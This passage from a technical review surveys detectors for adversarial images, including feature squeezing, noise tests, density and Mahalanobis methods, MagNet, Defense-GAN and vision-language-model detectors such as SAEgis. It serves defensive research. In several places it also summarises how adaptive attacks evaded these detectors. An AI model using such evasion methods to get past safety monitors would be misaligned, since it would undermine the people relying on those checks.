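Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM images are harder to detect because the changes are larger, and their squeezers are best at removing small ones. This may explain the FGSM result, but it doesn't fit BIM. In their data, BIM changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.37, while the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner changed them by at least 0.45 and was much easier to detect. BIM may be harder to detect because it keeps raising the classifier's error after the label has changed, which could make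 its effect harder to reverse. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and the companion paper suggests that this is why simple squeezing works so well against it.

Feature squeezing more easily detects attacks that make small, fragile changes, because its score rises when the classifier's prediction is easy to reverse. PixelDefend's likelihood test, which uses PixelCNN, more easily detects large, stable changes because it responds to the unpredictable detail that an attack adds.

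Xu and colleagues also compared their detector with MagNet, which uses a network trained on clean images to rebuild the incoming image. They adjusted their thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates, which were 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, MagNet caught 95.61% of successful adversarial images and feature squeezing caught 78.75%. Feature squeezing did better on CIFAR-10, catching 61.88% compared with MagNet's 50.46%. Its detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms an operator can accept. Cutting its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered its detection rate from 84.53% to 61.88%.

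Squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged, so an operator can combine it with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, using the squeezed image for classification instead of detection. Under PGD with a budget of 0.4, accuracy was 87.60% with the 1-bit filter alone, 14.84% with adversarial training alone, and 94.21% with both. The adversarial training had used a budget of 0.3, which probably explains its low accuracy at 0.4. The attacks were not adapted to the filter, so these results are little evidence of how well the combination would resist an attacker who knew about it.

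### When the attacker knows about the squeezers

To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels in much the same way before and after squeezing. Xu and colleagues considered this much harder than fooling the classifier alone, and they tested this view on MNIST with an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of the detector.

With no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack succeeded for 68% of the images when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next class, and 24% when the target was the least likely class. But many of the resulting digits were badly distorted. When the attack succeeded with any wrong label allowed, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues argue that such results are a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the picture.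 With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% for any wrong label and to 0% for both targets.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers say they clipped the changes to the budget, and if they did so only after the attack finished, the attack never searched for the best images within that budget. The test also covered only MNIST, where squeezing has the least effect on clean images. They did not run it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no suitable implementation of non-local means.

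They also made the squeezer unpredictable by drawing the cut-off between black and white from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of always using 0.5. The success rate of attacks seeking any wrong label, again with no limit on the change, fell from 68% to 17%. When the attacker planned for several possible cut-offs, the rate rose to 46.5%, although the images became even more distorted.

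Other researchers found the detector much less effective. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier version and found that an attacker who knew about it could evade it on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried, with an average L2 change of only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) found that existing attacks at stronger settings could succeed nearly 100% of the time against the joint detectors on both datasets.

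Xu and colleagues say their figure is 68%, rather than the 100% that He and colleagues reported, because they used a different MNIST classifier and a much lower threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. This is plausible for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 such a low threshold would reject far too many clean images. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images that He and colleagues made had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so by the detector's measure they were more stable than the clean images.

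These tests therefore support the assumption about clean images more than the assumption about attacks. The definition of an adversarial image doesn't require its effect to depend on detail that squeezing removes. That dependence is common when an attack makes the smallest possible change, as most attacks in the original evaluation did.

### Testing stability with random noise

A detector can also add random noise to an image, rather than remove detail, and measure how the classifier's output changes. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presents a test that assumes adversarial images are less robust to noise than clean ones. The test uses logits, the scores a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities.

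Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for an image x, and let z be any other class. If f_y and f_z are the logits and η is random noise, the test measures

g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

and averages it over many samples of noise. A large positive value means that noise favours z over the predicted class. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test subtracts the usual value of g for clean images of that pair and divides by its standard deviation. It flags the image if the result is above the threshold for any class z.

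For example, suppose the classifier labels an image "cat", with a logit of 9 for cat and 6 for dog. When noise is added, the logits average 7.5 for cat and 7 for dog. The dog logit minus the cat logit rises from −3 to −0.5, so g is 2.5. If g averages 0.5 for clean cat images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, this image is 5 standard deviations above the average. The test would probably flag it, and the result also suggests that the image originally showed a dog.

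Roth and colleagues investigated why noise has this effect. Adversarial images were on average farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones (an L2 distance of 0.37, compared with 0.27), so being closer to a boundary does not explain it. They found that an adversarial image tends to sit in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded by the region of the correct class. Noise pushes it sideways towards that region. On average this raised the probability of the correct class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the most probable. Noise alone therefore does not usually restore the correct label, even though its effect is large enough to detect.

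The test did better than feature squeezing against static attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 8/255, it caught 99.1% of adversarial images for a wide ResNet and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% for all five classifiers, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. For Carlini-Wagner images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. However, its thresholds were set using both adversarial and clean images, while feature squeezing uses only clean ones.

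Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who took the noise into account. Detection fell to between 71% and 81% on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, and they concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the test. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 0% with the same budget of 8/255, while fooling the classifier every time. The test flagged clean images more often than these adversarial ones. Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that a defense can detect all adversarial images by using peculiarities of those from standard attacks.

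### Stability tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors keep the basic idea but change the image in more ways. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a detector that flips, warps, blurs, brightens, compresses and partly covers an image, then measures how often the predicted label changes and how much the classifier's internal features vary. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports that covering part of an adversarial image makes a ResNet's predictions much less stable than covering part of a clean one.

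Another variation trains a second classifier on compressed images. In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025), FGSM images with a budget of 0.02 reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 62.72%, while a classifier trained on compressed images labelled 81.59% correctly. The detector flags an image when the two classifiers disagree by more than a threshold. As in feature squeezing, the threshold is set using clean images, but here it is high enough that all of those images pass.

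Kaul and colleagues' detector squeezes an image by rounding each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit for each pixel determines whether it rounds up or down. A value of 0.38, for instance, becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's nearest neighbours after this rounding with its nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space. On CIFAR-10, it reached 97.9% accuracy against AutoAttack. Against adaptive attacks on three datasets, accuracy was between 84% and 90%, but the attacker in those tests didn't know the secret bits. The results therefore depend on keeping the bits secret, much as Xu and colleagues' randomised cut-off depended on the attacker not knowing its value.

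Squeezing is also used with models that answer questions about images. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it as a baseline, scoring how much the quality of a model's answer changes when the image is transformed. Computing this score requires knowing the correct answer, so it works for comparing attacks in an experiment but not for screening new images.

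The assumption about clean images can fail because ordinary processing can make them look unstable too. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector based on instability did well in a pilot but failed under realistic conditions, because resaving a real image as a JPEG produced nearly the same signal as an attack. The cosine similarity between the two signals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was between 0.92 and 0.96. For natural noise and blur, the similarity to the attack signal was below 0.70. Real images saved at low JPEG quality almost always caused false alarms, so the researchers concluded that the signal could not identify attacks on images whose compression history is unknown.

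## Does estimating density in the classifier's own features work better?

Most of an image's pixel likelihood comes from fine detail that has little to do with what the image shows. Many detectors therefore estimate the density of the classifier's features, which are the values it computes in its hidden layers. This is easier because there are fewer features than pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while the last hidden layer of a typical ResNet outputs 512 numbers. Features also reflect what an image shows better than pixels do. Two photographs of horses may differ at almost every pixel, but the classifier has to give both features that lead to the label "horse".

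Using the classifier's features worked better for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The likelihood from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.083 on this task. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead measured how far an image's features were from those of the CIFAR-10 training images, and achieved an area of 0.939.

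Feature space has a weakness against attacks, however. The classifier computes its label from the features in its last hidden layer, so every successful attack moves those features into the wrong class's region, where the features of clean images from that class also lie. A detector can work only if the attack leaves the features in a part of the region where clean images are rare, and an attack does not have to do that.

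### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated density by placing a small bell curve on the features of each training image and averaging the curves. If the classifier gives image x the label t, the density is

K(x) = (1/N) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the N training images of class t, φ(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer, and σ is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the curves. A low K(x) counts against the image. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.0001. (The formula as Carlini and Wagner print it lacks the minus sign, which would make the density grow with distance. This is evidently a misprint.)

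Kernel density estimation assumes that a class's density varies smoothly on the scale of σ, but not that the class has any particular shape. If σ is too small, the gaps between training images look empty, and if it is too large, the class blurs into its surroundings. Feinman and colleagues made a more specific assumption about attacks, that an adversarial image would leave the manifold of its true class and approach that of the wrong class without reaching it. When they followed BIM step by step on a few MNIST digits, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed.

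Density might fail for an image that lands very close to the wrong class, so they added a second measure. They ran the classifier 50 times, each time switching off a random half of the units in certain layers (a technique called dropout), and used the variation in its output to estimate its uncertainty.

The density score needs only clean images, but the combined detector also needs labelled adversarial ones. Feinman and colleagues used images from all their attacks to fit a logistic regression, a simple trained formula that weighs the two measures. The combined detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. Within CIFAR-10 it ranged from 0.722 for FGSM to 0.954 for a version of BIM that kept altering the image well after the label had changed. The images counted as clean included some with random noise as strong as the attack, so the detector could not do well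 just by recognising noise.

Carlini and Wagner re-tested kernel density alone. It detected their static attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of their Carlini-Wagner images. The teams used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version, which limits the number of altered pixels, changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 2.70, compared with about 0.2 for Carlini and Wagner's. Larger changes may push the features further from where clean images lie.

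On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack by adding a penalty to their usual objective:

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. The attack succeeded, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. An attack that estimated density from only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, worked with the same average change.

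The dropout measure was harder to evade. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of static Carlini-Wagner images, and evading it took an average change of 1.1, about five times the usual. The change was still invisible, and the adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### Estimating a ratio of densities

It is hard to estimate a density accurately, and a detector may only need to know whether two sets of images have the same one. Gondara (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates*, fits the ratio

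r(x) = p_clean(x) / p_new(x)

directly by least squares, without estimating either density separately. If the new images come from the same distribution as the clean ones, the estimate should be close to 1. The method assumes no particular shape for the clean distribution and needs no labelled attacks. Unlike the other detectors in this section, it uses raw pixels, one colour channel at a time.

With 100 images in each set, the ratio on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.00 for two clean sets and 1.90 when one set contained FGSM images with a budget of 0.1. That budget is about 25 steps of pixel value, three times the commonly used 8. At a budget of 0.3, the ratio was about 26.

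These figures are averages over repeated comparisons, and Gondara gives no detection or false positive rates. The results for single images suggest that those rates matter, because a clean image can also score well above the expected 1. On MNIST, comparing one FGSM image with 100 clean ones gave an average ratio of 22.2, but comparing one clean image with 100 others gave 6.5. Gondara also describes an easy way for an attacker to evade detection, which is to lower the FGSM budget until the ratio is close enough to that of clean images. Images with ratios within 0.05 of the clean ratio still fooled the classifier.

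### Measuring the local dimension

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, instead of how many there are. If points are spread evenly over a plane, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. The growth rate so gives the dimension of the surface the points lie on.

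To define this at a single point, let F(r) be the share of images within distance r of it. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero, where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows. If F is proportional to rᵐ, the result is m. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

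Suppose one image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has four at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. Both sets average 2.5, so a detector based on average distance would treat the two images alike. But the estimated dimension is 1.7 for the first and 8.5 for the second, because the second image's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as they tend to be in high-dimensional space.

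Ma and colleagues assumed that the features of clean images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. An adversarial image should lie just off it, with neighbours from several classes that together span more dimensions. They estimated the dimension around each image at every layer of the classifier, using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 random clean images. They then trained a logistic regression on the estimates for labelled clean, noisy and adversarial images, so the detector is supervised.

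On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.989 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.824 for a single-step attack, compared with 0.914 and 0.649 for kernel density. When trained on the single-step attack alone, the LID detector still reached 0.933 for Carlini-Wagner images. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID estimate to its objective. Even when the detector used only one layer, the attack failed for 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

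That failure turned out to be weak evidence about robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that the detector missed high-confidence adversarial images even when the attacker knew nothing about it. They add that Ma and colleagues had not intended the detector as a defence.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training on high-confidence images would fix the problem. They trained a separate detector for each attack and confidence setting, which gives the defender an unrealistic advantage. On CIFAR-10, detection of Carlini-Wagner images fell from 89% at confidence 0 to 65% at confidence 10 and 43% at confidence 20. For a related attack called EAD, which also limits the sum of the absolute changes, detection was 43% even at confidence 0. A detector trained on all the confidence settings caught less than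 45% at every setting.

The detector also missed many adversarial images made on a different network. On MNIST, about 68% of such EAD images at confidence 40 both passed the detector and fooled the classifier. Most of the transferred CIFAR-10 images did not fool the classifier, so their detection rates, which fell as low as 1%, make the detector look worse than it was.

### The Mahalanobis distance

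Lee and colleagues assume a definite shape for the clean distribution. They model the features of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean μ_c, and give all classes the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the features spread in each direction and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from features f to class c is

d² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

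and the detection score is the smallest value over all classes. Dividing by the covariance means that a departure counts for more in a direction where clean features vary little.

For example, suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of the class with a larger Mahalanobis distance |
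|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/9) = 1.33 | 41% |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | √(4/0.25) = 4 | 0.03% |

With a threshold of 3, a detector using Euclidean distance would flag A and pass B. One using Mahalanobis distance would correctly flag B and pass A, because points like A are common in this class and points like B almost never occur.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by expanding the formula:

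d² = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when comparing classes. The remaining terms are linear in f, just like the final layer of an ordinary classifier. Gaussian features with a shared covariance would therefore lead to this kind of classifier. But having such a classifier doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be. As evidence, they report that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using the classifier's own output. This tests only the terms that differ between classes, but the detection score also depends on the first term.

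Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also makes it easier to estimate. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) presents a feature-based detector that did worse than the Mahalanobis distance against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-100, and suggests that unstable covariance estimates were the cause.

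The basic distance uses only clean data, but the full detector also uses adversarial images. It nudges the image slightly to reduce the distance, computes a score at several layers, and combines the scores using a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues trained the regression either on the attack they were testing or on FGSM alone. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In this comparison, they paired kernel density with the classifier's confidence.

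| Detector | Trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | Same attack | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| Kernel density and confidence | FGSM | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Same attack | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | FGSM | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
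| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector did best in every column, and its performance dropped little when it was trained only on FGSM, except on DeepFool. Training on one attack can make a detector fail badly on another. After training on FGSM, the kernel density detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.162 for BIM, so it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than BIM images. All these attacks were static, meaning they were not adapted to evade the detectors.

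### Why the Mahalanobis distance detects attacks

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the method works for a different reason than Lee and colleagues gave. They consider the assumption that all classes share a covariance implausible, because a classifier of this kind decides largely by the angle of the feature vector, so each class spreads outwards from the centre in its own direction.

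To find out which parts of the distance help with detection, they split it by principal component of the features. The squared distance is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the image's position along component i and λᵢ is the variance of clean features along it. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a classifier using only the first 9 of the 512 components was as accurate as one using all of them, at 94.1%, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But those 503 were better than the first 9 for detecting images of house numbers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941 compared with 0.881. Using all 512 gave 0.939.

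Modeling the classes separately also sometimes makes little difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the separate classes with one Gaussian for all images. When trained on the attack it faced, this detector reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.958 for Carlini-Wagner images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 0.959 for the original. In other cases the single Gaussian was worse. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, for example, the area fell from 0.853 to 0.735.

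The Mahalanobis distance therefore seems to work much like Hendrycks and Gimpel's early test on pixels, by magnifying small departures in directions where clean images vary little. This should help an adaptive attacker. If the classifier barely uses those directions, the attacker can try to return the values along them to normal while keeping the wrong label. An earlier detector by Li and Li, which also used principal components of hidden layers, did poorly even against a static attack. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and found that its first stage caught 56% of their adversarial CIFAR-10 images while flagging 40% of clean ones.

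*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) directly tests an adaptive attack on the Mahalanobis distance, but with unusual images. Unlike ordinary adversarial images, they change a great deal while the classifier keeps its original label. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the distance caught all of the static attack's images. When the attacker added a small penalty on the distance to the attack's objective, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The L2 change was about 12, far more than an 8-step budget allows. The experiment shows that an attacker can bring features back to where clean images lie, but not that a small budget is enough to do so.

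The Gaussian model also fits the features of some modern networks poorly. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of ImageNet classifiers' feature vectors often varied much more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. This affected how well the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, a SwinV2 network missed 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, while a less accurate classifier whose features fitted the model better missed 31.3%.

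The detector tended to accept images with short feature vectors, whatever they showed. Single-colour images often produce such vectors, so this method can miss them, as pixel likelihood does, though for a different reason. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 networks. Müller and Hein tested unfamiliar images, not attacks, so it remains unclear whether this correction helps against an attacker.

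### Detectors for vision-language models

Recent detectors apply these ideas to vision-language models, which can describe a picture or answer questions about it. An attack on such a model typically makes it describe something that isn't in the picture. Most of the detectors learn from attacked images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes several. One, called PIP, trains a classifier on the model's attention maps for an irrelevant question, which record how much weight the model gives each part of the input. Another learns a single direction in the hidden layers that separates attacked images from clean ones. HiddenDetect compares the hidden layers with a direction associated with refusing a request, so it doesn't model clean images either. *GeoDetect*, which was tested on CLIP features, is closer to the original idea of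 modeling clean images.

The paper's own detector, SAEgis, combines both approaches. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the values in a hidden layer by combining a few patterns from a large set. SAEgis has 32,768 patterns, of which 64 can be active at a time. The researchers trained it on 500,000 samples without attacks. They then ran 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through it and picked the 256 patterns that responded most strongly to the adversarial images relative to the clean ones. The detection score is the average number of these patterns active in each part of the image. The researchers set the threshold using only clean images, aiming to flag 2% of them.

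The researchers also tried a version that needs no adversarial images, using the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the detection score. This error was almost the same for clean and adversarial images, so the autoencoder's model of clean data was not enough on its own. The researchers needed adversarial images to choose which patterns the detector should count, but ten were enough for fairly good results.

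Combining three layers, SAEgis caught an average of 97% of adversarial images from the same dataset as the images used to pick the patterns, and 96% of those from a different dataset. The false positive rate was less stable. In one test, the researchers picked the patterns and set the threshold using medical images, then switched to ordinary photographs. SAEgis caught 99 of 100 adversarial images but flagged 16 of 100 clean ones, eight times the intended rate. A simpler detector, which compared each image's hidden values with the averages for clean and adversarial images, caught all 100 adversarial images but flagged 96 of the clean ones.

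When the attack changed, detection depended on which layer the patterns came from. The researchers picked patterns using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on a newer one, M-Attack. On one dataset of natural images, detection was only 35% with patterns from the layer that passes visual information to the language model. It was 91% with patterns from an early visual layer and 99% with patterns from all three layers together. The researchers think early layers respond to fine texture, which different attacks disturb in similar ways. An attacker who knew about SAEgis could try to avoid activating the 256 patterns, but the experiments covered only static attacks, which don't adapt to the detector.

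## Can reconstruction or a generative classifier stand in for density?

A detector can measure how closely a model of clean images reproduces the incoming image, instead of estimating the image's density. If the model can produce only realistic images, the gap between an image and its reproduction approximates the image's distance from the data manifold. A rare but realistic image should pass, because this distance doesn't depend on how common the image is. The method works only if the model reproduces clean images well and adversarial ones badly.

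### MagNet's autoencoder

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output. An encoder converts the image into hidden values, and a decoder converts those back into an image. They trained the autoencoder on clean images alone. The detection score is the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output and the norm is either L2 or L1. To set the threshold, they scored clean images not used in training and limited the false positive rate to 0.1% for each of two MNIST detectors and 0.5% for the CIFAR-10 one.

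On CIFAR-10, they also compared the classifier's outputs for x and AE(x), much as feature squeezing does. When the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the same class both times, the two outputs are nearly identical and comparing them reveals little, so they divided the logits by 10 or 40 before converting them to probabilities. This spreads the probability over more classes.

An image that passes the detectors goes to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output replaces the image before classification. The detectors are supposed to reject images far from the manifold, and the reformer is supposed to move nearby images back to it.

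Meng and Chen counted MagNet as successful whenever it either flagged an adversarial image or labelled it correctly. Against static attacks on MNIST, it succeeded at least 99% of the time in nine of ten tests, and 92.0% of the time against the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack. Some of these attacks were very weak. For example, the undefended classifier was still 96.8% accurate against FGSM with a budget of 0.005. On CIFAR-10, success rates ranged from 76.3% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

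On CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected most Carlini-Wagner images made at low confidence, and the detectors caught most of those made at high confidence. Protection was weaker at intermediate confidence levels but stayed above 80%.

MagNet did not withstand an attacker who knew the autoencoder. When Meng and Chen removed the detectors and attacked the reformer and classifier together, accuracy fell to about 0%. They proposed training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. Accuracy was then about 81% on images made to fool one of the eight. This is roughly what random selection should give, since MagNet uses an autoencoder other than the attacked one seven times in eight, and it then labelled about 93% of the images correctly. Meng and Chen did not test an attack aimed at several autoencoders at once.

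Carlini and Wagner re-tested MagNet in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) and evaded it without knowing its autoencoders' parameters. Their attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, while the average L2 change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective against EAD, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

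### Reproducing too much or too little

The earlier two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. In that example, clean data lie on a line and the classifier mislabels points with x between 0 and 0.02. The table gives the distance from each point to the nearest point that a model can produce.

| The model can produce | Clean point (0.3, 0) | Adversarial (0.01, 0.1) | Adversarial (0.01, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
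| Every point in the plane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly the line | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the line | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model that can produce any image copies the attack along with the image, so its reconstruction error is always zero. The error is larger on the clean point than on either adversarial point if the model can produce too little. Even the perfect model fails to detect (0.01, 0), which lies on the line. It would flag (0.01, 0.1) but could not repair it, because the nearest point on the line is (0.01, 0), which the classifier also mislabels.

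MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder may reproduce too much of its input. Its hidden layers hold three values per pixel, as many as the image itself, so their size doesn't force it to discard any detail. Meng and Chen trained it to remove slight random noise, which discourages simple copying but doesn't guarantee that it will remove a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

Reconstruction can even move an adversarial image farther from the clean original. Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a similar defence that rebuilds each image before classification, and fooled it every time. The adversarial images' average distance from the clean originals was 4.3 before rebuilding and 5.8 after.

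### Searching a generator's inputs

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images look realistic. Defense-GAN keeps only the generator, G, and searches for

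z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

It starts from R random lists and improves each one with L steps of gradient descent. The classifier then labels the best reproduction, G(z*), instead of x. The squared distance between the two, ‖G(z*) − x‖², can also serve as a detection score.

A perfectly trained generator with enough capacity could in theory reproduce clean images almost exactly, but in practice the result depends on how long the search runs. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with ten random starts. The attack is FGSM with a budget of 0.3, applied to a substitute classifier.

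| Search steps | Clean images | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Too few steps produce a reproduction that is too rough even for clean digits. Adding steps keeps raising accuracy on clean images, but too many lower accuracy on FGSM images because the search begins to reproduce some of the attack's noise. The number of starts matters even more. With 100 steps, accuracy on clean images rose from 70.4% with one start to 99.7% with twenty. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that these settings may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

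More steps and starts also improved detection, but small perturbations remained hard to detect at low false positive rates.

Samangouei and colleagues expected informed attacks to be difficult, because the attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of the search. Song and colleagues had made a similar argument for PixelDefend. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack that Samangouei and colleagues describe as white-box, Defense-GAN kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on four MNIST classifiers. On gender classification from photographs of faces, it kept 75% to 82%.

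These results did not hold up. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) cite re-tests by Athalye and colleagues as evidence that defences of this kind, including Defense-GAN and MagNet, are ineffective. They argue that the defences fail because many adversarial images still look like ordinary data and the classifier labelling the reproduction is as vulnerable as before.

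### Classifying with a model of each class

A generative classifier removes the separate classifier. It models p(x|y), the density of images within each class y, and derives the label from those densities. The joint density of an image and a label can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x|y) · p(y) = p(y|x) · p(x)

Dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x|c) · p(c)

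Here p(y) is the share of images in class y, and the sum runs over all classes c. Since p(x) is the same for every class, the most probable label is the one with the largest p(x|y) · p(y). p(x) is also the density of the image regardless of its label, so the same calculation can show that the image fits no class well.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and −log p(x) averages 100 nats for clean images, with a standard deviation of 10. The detector rejects any image more than three standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is 130 nats.

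| | log p(x given cat) | log p(x given dog) | Probability of cat | −log p(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −100 | −110 | 99.995% | 100.7 | accept as cat |
| Image B | −160 | −170 | 99.995% | 160.7 | reject |

For both images, "cat" is about 22,000 times as likely as "dog", so an ordinary classifier that reported only class probabilities could not distinguish the two images. The generative classifier rejects image B because it would be an extremely unusual cat and an even more unusual dog.

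*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) calls this marginal detection. It also proposes logit detection, which applies a separate threshold for each class to log p(x, y) for the predicted label. The two are closely related in a generative classifier because the predicted class contributes the largest term to p(x). With ten classes, log p(x, y) is therefore at most 2.3 nats below log p(x). The paper's third test flags images whose class probabilities differ too much from the usual ones for the predicted class, which helps catch ambiguous images.

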